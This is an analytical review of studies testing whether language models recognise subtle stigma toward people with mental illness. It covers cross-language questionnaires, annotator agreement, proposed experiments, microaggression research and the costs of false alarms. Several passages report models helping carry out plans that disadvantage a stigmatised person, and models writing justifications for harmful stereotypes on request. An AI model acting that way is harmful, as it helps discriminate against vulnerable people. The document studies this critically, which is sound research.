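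The requests differ too. Someone who is the target may be asking how to cope, and a helpful answer needn't contain any stigma. The group conversations were written by an AI, which was instructed to include a plan that already disadvantaged the target by the seventh of eight turns. The last speaker then asked an assistant for help with wording, fairness or logistics. A model that does what the speaker asks will often help carry out the plan, whether or not it shares the belief behind it.

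In standard group conversations, where one speaker was the target and another defended them, 80 per cent of the replies contained stigma. This rose to 97.5 per cent when the researchers replaced both with speakers who supported the stigma. The rise may reflect models following the prevailing view in a conversation. But replacing these speakers also removed the only people who gave the model a reason to object, so again the result doesn't settle what the model would have assumed on its own.

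When replying to the harmless texts, the eight models introduced stigmatising assumptions without encouragement in only 14 of roughly 4,900 replies. This is limited evidence that they don't share those assumptions, because the researchers had told the AI that wrote the texts to keep identity out of the conflict. A model has little opportunity to be condescending about depression when the text describes, for example, a dispute about a bus timetable. A fairer test would mention that a colleague has depression, express no view about the colleague and ask for ordinary advice.

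Dutta and colleagues made a more extreme request, asking open models to justify harmful stereotypes about people with mental-health conditions. Several widely used models endorsed the stereotypes, though results varied by model and condition. A model that produces a justification on request may share the stereotype or may just be following instructions.

A tendency to side with the user explains the replies better than it explains the missed remarks about Avery. In the detection experiments, the user is a researcher who asks a neutral question and expresses no opinion about Avery. The only agreement comes from Nova, within the text being checked. In Xu and Hu's printed example, a participant worries about a "possible violent outburst", and Nova answers that this is valid and that "safety matters hugely". A model could take this approval as a sign that the remark was acceptable. Comparing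 the same snippets with and without Nova's replies would show whether it does.

### The same interviews in Chinese

Xu and Hu came closest to testing the shared-assumption hypothesis directly. They reasoned that models might reproduce more stigma in Chinese than in English, because research links mental illness in Chinese and other East Asian settings to shame and loss of face. If so, switching the language would change a model's apparent attitudes, and researchers could check whether its ability to recognise stigma changed too.

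They first gave GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B questionnaires in both languages. A higher score means more stigma.

| Questionnaire | Whose view it asks about | Scale | GPT-4o: English, Chinese | Qwen3: English, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devaluation–Discrimination Scale | Most people's | 1–7 | 3.65, 3.85 | 3.30, 3.30 |
| Depression Stigma Scale, perceived | Most people's | 1–6 | 2.21, 2.73 | 3.00, 3.14 |
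| Depression Stigma Scale, personal | One's own | 1–6 | 1.33, 1.55 | 2.00, 2.44 |
| Mental Illness Stigma Scale | One's own | 1–7 | 4.39, 4.44 | 4.38, 4.53 |
| Questions about described people | One's own | 1–5 | 2.61, 2.92 | 2.91, 3.12 |
| Self-stigma of seeking help | One's own, about oneself | 1–5 | 2.33, 2.86 | 2.20, 2.41 |
| Stigma among health workers | One's own, as a professional | 1–5 | 1.75, 2.20 | 2.40, 2.56 |

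Scores were higher in Chinese in 13 of the 14 comparisons and tied in the other. Nearly all the differences were statistically significant, but their consistent direction is more persuasive than the p-values. The researchers asked each question 100 times, with a setting that makes a model give almost the same answer every time, and apparently counted every answer as separate evidence, which is how a difference of 0.05 on a seven-point scale could reach significance.

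The first two rows are also weak evidence of what a model assumes, because their questions are about what most people believe. A model could report more prejudice among Chinese speakers without reproducing any of it.

As the hypothesis predicts, the language that raised the stigma scores also lowered both models' recall on the interviews, by about 4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 11 for Qwen.

The gap between English and Chinese is small for GPT-4o. It recognised 31 stigmatising snippets only in English and 16 only in Chinese, so it recognised 15 fewer of the 388 in Chinese. Its English recall also varied by almost as much between tests, from 0.466 in the main test to an average of 0.502 in a later check on what seems to be the same task, although the researchers combined the repeated answers differently. The evidence for a gap is stronger for Qwen, which recognised 54 snippets only in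 English and 13 only in Chinese.

The comparison between the models goes against the hypothesis. In English, Qwen scored higher than GPT-4o on personal stigma toward depression, on the questions about described people and on stigma among health workers. Yet Qwen identified more of the stigma in the interviews. GPT-4o averaged 1.33 on the personal depression scale, with little variation between answers, which implies that it disagreed or strongly disagreed with every statement, including one that calls depression a sign of personal weakness. It still missed more than half of the stigmatising snippets, so those misses are not caused by an assumption that shows up in its answers to direct questions.

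The two models' changes between languages give mixed evidence. GPT-4o's scores rose more than Qwen's on five of the seven measures, but its recall fell less. On the personal depression scale, the closest to Avery's case, Qwen's score rose twice as much as GPT-4o's, and its recall fell more than twice as much. Two models are too few to choose between these patterns.

### Why language is a blunt instrument

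Even a clear result would not show that the change in attitude caused the misses, because switching from English to Chinese also changes which training text the model draws on, how well it understands the snippet and how readily it answers "yes".

The snippets also changed in translation. Xu and Hu translated them by machine, had GPT-4.1 check that the translations preserved the meaning, and inspected a random sample by hand. In their printed example, a participant would "definitely be on guard, but try to help him". The Chinese version is closer to "I would certainly be more alert, but would also do my best to help him", which makes the offer of help sound warmer. Small shifts like this can remove the subtle stigma that a model is supposed to notice. If language models overlook subtle stigma, GPT-4.1 may also have failed to notice when a translation lost it.

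The researchers repeated the test with a second translation program, and recall was again lower in Chinese, by 4 points for GPT-4o and 11 for Qwen. A fault in one program is therefore a less likely cause, but both programs could have lost the same hedges or idioms.

Xu and Hu's other check removed the sentence telling the model to act as a competent annotator. They present the result as support for their main finding because recall was still lower in Chinese, but precision also fell. The counts below are calculated from the published scores.

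| Without the annotator role | Misses (of 388) | False alarms (of 441) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 184 | 15 |
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 237 | 31 |
| Qwen3, English | 170 | 28 |
| Qwen3, Chinese | 213 | 41 |

Both models missed more stigmatising snippets and wrongly flagged more harmless ones, so they had become worse at telling the two apart, not just more reluctant to flag text. This seems to reflect difficulty with the translated interviews more than a change of attitude.

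A third possibility is that Chinese prompts may make these models more cautious about labelling either mental illness or stigma as serious. The evidence comes from a separate task, in which the models rated how depressed the writers of social media posts were. GPT-4o underestimated the severity of 43 posts only when prompted in Chinese and of 11 only when prompted in English, and Qwen showed a similar difference.

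### What an experiment would have to vary

To test the hypothesis properly, researchers would have to change one assumption in a model without changing its language, its reading ability or its general readiness to flag text. They could do this by fine-tuning two copies of an open model. One copy would be trained on everyday stories and advice in which people recover from depression by wanting to. The other would get the same stories, except that recovery takes time and treatment. Neither set would mention stigma or contain labels.

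The researchers would then need to measure several things:

1. Whether the training worked. Each copy would give advice about someone with depression in reply to a user who expresses no opinion about them.
2. Whether the first copy misses more remarks like "can be overcome if they want". Each remark would have a reworded partner that expresses the same hope without the condition, so that false alarms would show up too.
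3. Whether it misses more of everything. If the first copy also overlooks remarks that treat Avery as fragile, which its training never touched, it has probably just become less inclined to flag text.

For the second measurement, if one copy recognised 50 per cent of remarks and the other 40 per cent, the researchers would need about 385 remarks per copy to detect the difference four times in five, assuming each copy judged a different set. The interview test set contains roughly that many stigmatising snippets of all kinds. The researchers would need fewer remarks if both copies judged the same ones.

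The researchers could separate shared assumptions from siding with the user by presenting the same remark as the user's own opinion, as that of someone the user disagrees with, and as an unattributed quotation. If the model misses the remark because it shares the assumption, misses should be about equally common in all three cases. If it is siding with the user, it should miss the remark mostly when the opinion is the user's own. To compare languages, the researchers would also need interviews conducted in Chinese and labelled by people who grew up speaking it. They would need to translate these into English, as well as translating English interviews into Chinese.

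## Who decides that a well-meant remark is stigmatising, and does it do harm?

Every test so far has counted a model as wrong when its answer differed from the annotators' label. That makes sense only if people can apply the labels consistently and if the remarks labelled stigmatising matter. Consistency is easy to measure. Whether the remarks matter depends largely on their effect on people with a mental illness, which few studies have measured.

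### How often annotators agree

Meng and colleagues' two annotators gave the same label to 87.4 per cent of the snippets and differed on about 520. They seldom disagreed about the type of stigma. Usually one saw stigma and the other saw none, and whether a model has missed stigma depends on that same judgement.

Their kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.71, slightly lower than their 87.4 per cent agreement implies. With the mix of labels in the final collection, two people would agree on about 33 per cent of snippets by chance, which would give a kappa of about 0.81. The lower figure may also cover snippets that one annotator had marked as unusable. Kappa ranged from 0.53 to 0.79 between batches and was 0.66 in the last and largest one. The researchers noticed that standards were hard to keep consistent over such a long job.

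Given the full codebook, GPT-4o matched the final labels on 83.5 per cent of the test snippets. The people who made the labels did better, each matching about 94 per cent on average, if their discussions always settled a disagreement in favour of one of them. A fairer comparison would be with a newcomer who had read the codebook but missed the discussions.

Baes and colleagues had texts annotated by two psychology professors and two doctoral students, all specialists in stigma. On average, two annotators agreed on whether a text contained stigma 66 per cent of the time. Each text had three annotators, and the figures for each pair imply that all three agreed only about half the time. In one round of 150 texts, a new annotator flagged 67 per cent as containing stigma, while two experienced colleagues flagged 30 and 25 per cent.

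Even the experienced pair had less in common than those rates suggest:

1. One flagged 45 texts, the other flagged 37, and they gave the same answer on 104. The counts only work if both flagged the same 18 texts and both passed the same 86.
2. Kappa estimates chance agreement from each person's own rate, which gives 0.300 × 0.247 + 0.700 × 0.753 = 0.601. They actually agreed on 0.693 of the texts, so kappa is (0.693 − 0.601) / (1 − 0.601), or 0.23.
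3. Baes and colleagues report a different measure, Gwet's AC1. It takes the average rate, here q = 0.273, and estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q) = 0.397. AC1 is therefore (0.693 − 0.397) / (1 − 0.397), or 0.49.

Both calculations use the same answers. Researchers often prefer AC1 for rare labels, because kappa can be very low when almost every text gets the same label, even if two people nearly always agree. But the choice of measure matters a lot here, because Baes and colleagues' overall AC1 of 0.40 corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.2, far below the 0.71 for the interviews.

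Claude Sonnet 4.6, given only a definition of stigma, agreed with the experts' final labels about as well as the experts had agreed with one another before discussing their disagreements. Kappa was about 0.2 in both cases, but the two figures cover somewhat different sets of texts, so they are only roughly comparable.

Meng and colleagues' annotators had an easier job in some ways, because they judged answers about one fictional person and practised together until their kappa reached 0.6. Their agreement shows that people can learn to apply the codebook consistently, but not that its rules are good. Two people who both count extra caution as fear will tend to agree even if that rule is wrong.

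### Two disputed examples

Two of the worked examples in Meng and colleagues' prompt are hard to defend.

In the example of coercive segregation, a participant opposes putting Avery in hospital unless Avery is a danger to someone, and suggests "talking therapy, if possible, or small steps" instead. Mixed answers count as stigmatising, so one stigmatising statement is enough. That statement is most likely the suggestion of therapy, because under the rules it is stigmatising to suggest that people need treatment. But "if possible" hardly imposes anything, and the participant had been asked whether Avery should be in hospital. The other possibility is the exception for danger, which many people would make for anyone.

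In the example of fear, the participant isn't frightened and warns against patronising Avery, but also says they would have to be more patient. Only the comment about patience could count as stigma, under the rule about extra caution. But patience isn't caution, and the participant makes the same objection to special treatment that Meng and colleagues make in their error analysis. In both examples, Nova praises the participant's kindness, and the prompt then gives a stigma label as the correct answer.

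Two other examples in the prompt, both about the tenancy, suggest a better test, which is whether the speaker would say the same about someone without the illness. One participant would find Avery more appealing as a tenant if they knew Avery was getting help, which the prompt labels as social distance. Another would rent to Avery as long as Avery kept the place tidy, which it labels as non-stigmatising. Both set a condition, but a landlord would expect any tenant to be tidy. The exception for danger passes this test, while the extra patience might not.

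A model that classified both disputed answers as harmless would disagree with the researchers' labels, but it would be much harder to show that it had misinterpreted the participants.

The rule about mixed statements is easier to defend than these examples. Someone who hears a slight may remember it however kind the rest of the answer was, and people do use kind openings to excuse what follows. But the rule counts against people who think aloud, who tend to say more. If each sentence independently had a 10 per cent chance of containing something an annotator would object to, a one-sentence answer would get a stigma label 10 per cent of the time and a four-sentence answer 34 per cent of the time.

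Meng and colleagues suggest releasing each annotator's original labels in a later version of the collection. Researchers could then check how many of GPT-4o's roughly 40 misses were snippets that one of the annotators had also judged not stigmatising. Treating those as plain failures of detection would be odd.

### Labels from people with lived experience

Baes and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't directly include the views of people who have had a mental illness. Meng and colleagues describe their two annotators' age, gender, ethnicity and training, but don't say whether either had ever had a mental illness.

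Jilka, Odoi and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying schizophrenia stigma on Twitter*, had researchers who had used mental-health services themselves label the tweets. Two of them labelled 746 English tweets containing words such as "schizophrenic" or "psychotic", and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed with a kappa of 0.75. They judged 40 per cent of the tweets stigmatising.

The team also asked an advisory group of young people who had used mental-health services which errors mattered most. The group wanted a model to miss as few stigmatising tweets as possible, and preferred one that was "too careful" to one that was "too lenient". The researchers compared eight simple models on this basis. The best was a support vector machine that classified tweets mainly by the words they contained. In a test on 150 tweets, it missed 3 of the 60 stigmatising ones and wrongly flagged 10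 of the other 90. The runner-up, a random forest, missed 11 and wrongly flagged 11.

Jilka and colleagues argue that the chosen model's 91 per cent accuracy shows the value of involving service users. They compare it with 64 per cent in an earlier study where a clinician and a student labelled the tweets. But the earlier study sorted tweets into stigma and seven other themes, which is a harder task.

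The model also did worse with new raters. Another service user checked its answers on 797 new tweets and found roughly 406 stigmatising, of which the model had missed 102, or a quarter. In a separate blind test, two people rated each of two batches. The model's kappa with the raters was 0.65 and 0.63 in the first batch, but 0.31 and 0.49 in the second. Both raters of the second batch had used mental-health services and read the same tweets, but they did not share a threshold for calling a tweet stigmatising. By their labels, the model missed nearly the same number (96 and 99), so they must have differed mainly over the tweets it flagged.

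These labels may be weak evidence about kindly meant remarks, because much of what the service users agreed on was probably open hostility. The stigmatising tweets were clearly more negative in sentiment than the harmless ones, whereas Baes and colleagues found no reliable link between sentiment and stigma in their news and Reddit texts.

Later projects on other conditions have involved people with relevant experience in different ways. *StutterStigma-TR* (2026), a collection of Turkish posts about stuttering, had four annotators with clinical and academic experience, one of whom stutters, and another adult who stutters carried out an independent review. Disagreements kept arising over whether a post reported stigma or repeated it, and over subtle suggestions of incompetence. The same problems make distancing language and patronising talk hard to label.

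*AUTALIC* (2024), a collection of sentences about autistic people, had nine annotators, at least three of whom described themselves as neurodivergent. The team keeps the annotators' identities private, which protects them but prevents outsiders from checking whether the neurodivergent annotators judged the sentences differently.

Annotators' experience may also affect their labels only when they think about it. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had 104 people label ambiguous posts about immigration, religion and gender. Some first had a short guided conversation about their own experience, which a program turned into a first-person story for them to read. These annotators were more sensitive to harm, and their explanations relied less on the literal text and more on what they knew from their own lives. They often drew on a different experience from the one the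 researchers had screened for. Ambiguous posts have no agreed answer, so these annotators may have noticed real harm, or the exercise may have primed them to find it.

People with a mental illness are the best authority on how a remark sounds to them. But one person can't speak for everyone with the same diagnosis, and disabled readers of the mental-health story in Smith and colleagues' study often disagreed with each other. A benchmark could record the share of such readers who object to each remark. A model would then be penalised only slightly for not flagging a remark that half of them found harmless.

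### What the studies of harm measured

Jilka and colleagues cite earlier research showing that stigma in general makes people less likely to seek help. But that includes open contempt and lost jobs, so we can't assume that a well-meant remark like "she definitely needs to talk to someone" does the same harm.

Research on microaggressions comes closer. The word was coined in 1970 for subtle insults toward Black Americans, and researchers now also use it for brief everyday slights toward other groups. Ayhan, Sukut and colleagues (2024) note in *Microaggressions towards People with Mental Illness* that microaggressions often come from well-intentioned people who are unaware of the effect.

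Barber, Gronholm and colleagues (2019), in *Microaggressions towards people affected by mental health problems*, searched for publications on such slights and found 17, 12 of them empirical. In five studies, people with mental-health problems described their experiences through interviews, focus groups or mixed methods. They said that others, usually family, friends or health professionals, blamed them, stereotyped them or didn't take their experience seriously. One participant said that when they were happy, relatives asked, "Are you sure you're okay?" Another had friends who called people "so bipolar".

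These accounts are good evidence that remarks like those about Avery can hurt, but they can't show how often, because the researchers set out to collect slights. Someone who took a relative's question as ordinary concern would have had no reason to mention it.

Only two of the 17 publications covered the impact of microaggressions. In one, a focus-group study, participants described frustration, alienation and loss of self-esteem. The other, a survey of the general public, found that people who endorsed microaggressions were slightly less willing to fund mental-health care. That is a possible harm, but the survey didn't measure how microaggressions affect the people who hear them.

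In another survey in the review, people who endorsed microaggressions tended to score higher on authoritarianism and lower on benevolence, which the review defines as believing that people with a mental illness are innocent and naive. If benevolence were the main cause of microaggressions, we would expect these people to score higher on it. However, about 37 per cent of the respondents said they had a mental illness, so the sample wasn't typical of the public.

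The questionnaires also depend on disputed labels. *The Effects of Internet-Based Storytelling Programs (Amazing Adventure Against Stigma)*, a trial of stories meant to reduce stigma, used a 17-item scale of microaggressions. In one item, respondents say whether they would give someone close to them who had just disclosed a diagnosis "advice on how to remain stable". Agreeing counts as patronisation. Such advice can be patronising, but someone who has had the same illness might also give it, and a friend might welcome it.

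Experiments on pity mostly study the person who feels it. In the first study of *When seeing stigma creates paternalism*, 146 White Americans empathised with a Black person while focusing on that person's difficulties, resilience or neutral experiences. They then rated how helpless and competent the person was. Overall, the paper concludes that learning about disadvantage makes people see those affected as less competent. If the same is true of mental illness, sympathy could lower someone's standing even when no one intends it. The finding concerns race, though, and the people rated didn't report how the sympathy felt.

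Pity also has benefits. In *beliefs and emotions have different roles in generating attitudes*, a questionnaire study with 371 participants, people were less willing to help when they thought the cause of a mental illness was controllable. Pity and anger fully accounted for the link between that belief and willingness to help in person. Discouraging pity might therefore make people less willing to help, unless they have another reason to.

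The evidence on minimisation and coercive phrasing is even more indirect. Barber and colleagues' review includes interviews with people whose experience others had dismissed, but the interviews don't show whether those people later became more ill or stopped asking for help. Research on perceived coercion mostly relies on patients' accounts of admission and treatment, where professionals may be able to overrule them. A bystander giving emphatic advice to a fictional character has no such power, so results from hospitals can't show how much that advice matters.

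### The dispute over microaggression research

The psychologist Scott Lilienfeld's criticism of microaggression research mainly concerned race, but his objections apply here too. According to Barber and colleagues, he argued that the concept has fuzzy boundaries and includes contradictory behaviour. Researchers have listed both ignoring minority students in class and paying attention to them as microaggressions. He also argued that personality affects how readily people perceive slights, and that the same traits might affect their mental health. If so, a correlation between reported slights and depression would not show that the slights caused the depression.

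The contradiction is less serious than it sounds, because opposite behaviours can both be insulting. A teacher can insult a student by never calling on them or by treating them as the spokesperson for their race. Similarly, a speaker can belittle depression by calling recovery easy, or insult the person who has it by calling recovery hopeless. But this defence relies on context, and a detector often has only the text of the remark.

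The objection about personality is harder to answer with most of the existing data. *Perceived microaggressions and migrant health in Germany* found that migrants who reported more slights had poorer mental and physical health, and it cites similar correlations in American studies of 308 and 353 students. In studies like these, the same person reports both the slights and the symptoms, and someone who is already depressed may remember more slights or take more remarks as slights.

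Barber and colleagues describe a longitudinal study by Torres and colleagues in which one type of microaggression, having others underestimate one's ability, predicted depressive symptoms a year later. This type is close to patronising talk. But the link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for perceived stress, meaning how unpredictable, uncontrollable and overloaded people felt their lives were.

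Critics can take this to mean that stressed people both notice more slights and become more depressed. Defenders could answer that the slights may cause some of that stress. Minority stress theory, which underlies much of this research, holds that people in a hostile environment have to stay on guard, and that this wears them down. If slights cause stress and stress causes depression, then adjusting for stress removes the effect the study was looking for. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to measure slights, stress and symptoms repeatedly and see which changes first.

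Lilienfeld's criticism doesn't rule out the weaker claim that people can find a remark demeaning even if it never makes them ill. Many would want their friends to know. Evidence of depression a year later is needed to call a remark a danger to health, but not to call it disrespectful, and that evidence is lacking for kindly meant remarks about mental illness.

### What a wrong flag costs

False alarms matter more if the harm is uncertain. Baes and colleagues warn that a detector could flag clinical discussion, advocacy and people's accounts of their own illness or of the stigma they have faced. Deleting such posts would silence some of the people the detector is meant to protect.

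A false alarm could also affect the person who made the remark. *Effects of Promotion and Compunction Interventions on Real Intergroup Interactions* (Greenland, Xenias and Maio, 2017) reports two experiments in which female British students did a task with a male actor who they wrongly believed had a history of schizophrenia. In the first experiment (67 students), half were told to relax and enjoy the conversation. In the second (62 students), everyone took a computer test of attitudes and then received a made-up result saying they were either high or low in prejudice toward people with mental-health difficulties.

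| Average rating | Study 1: no instruction | Study 1: told to relax | Study 2: told "low in prejudice" | Study 2: told "high in prejudice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (1 to 7) | 5.04 | 5.82 | 6.11 | 5.31 |
| How friendly he seemed (1 to 7) | 6.20 | 6.50 | 6.72 | 6.36 |
| Stereotyping of him (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 1.98 | 1.74 | 2.29 |
| Worry about being prejudiced (−3 to 3) | −0.77 | −0.60 | −0.63 | −0.10 |

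Students told they were high in prejudice enjoyed the meeting less than those told they were low, and stereotyped the man more. This is only weak evidence that accusing people of prejudice backfires, because the second experiment had no group without feedback. Greenland and colleagues acknowledge that being told they were low in prejudice may have helped one group more than being told they were high hurt the other.

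The first experiment somewhat supports that explanation. On the first three measures, the students told they were prejudiced did slightly better than the students in the first experiment who were given no instruction. The comparison is rough because the samples and procedures differed. The accusation may still have been harmful in one way, since the accused group worried most about being prejudiced. A person who worries about every word may become as guarded as the participant who promised always to choose their words carefully around Avery.

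People may also underestimate how much their support helps. In *The Neurobehavioral Mechanisms Underlying Attitudes Toward People With Mental or Physical Illness*, 40 participants predicted that supportive messages would encourage mentally ill patients less than they would encourage physically ill patients or the participants themselves. If people already doubt that kind words will help, a tool that wrongly objects to those words could give them another reason to say nothing, though the study did not test this.

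The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If a miss is r times as bad, a detector should flag a remark when the probability that it is stigmatising exceeds 1/(1 + r). This threshold is 50 per cent if the two errors are equally bad and 20 per cent if a miss is four times as bad.

In Jilka and colleagues' study, meeting the young advisers' preference for fewer misses added few false alarms. On the 797 fresh tweets, the model they favoured missed 37 fewer stigmatising tweets than the random forest and wrongly flagged only about a dozen more, going by the published rates. Even someone who thought a false alarm twice as bad as a miss would have chosen it. Where stigma is rare, the same preference leads to many more false alarms. In the example of GPT-5.5 checking posts of which 2 per cent were stigmatising, each correct flag came with about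 23 wrong ones, so using the model to delete posts would make sense only if a miss were more than 23 times as bad as a false alarm.
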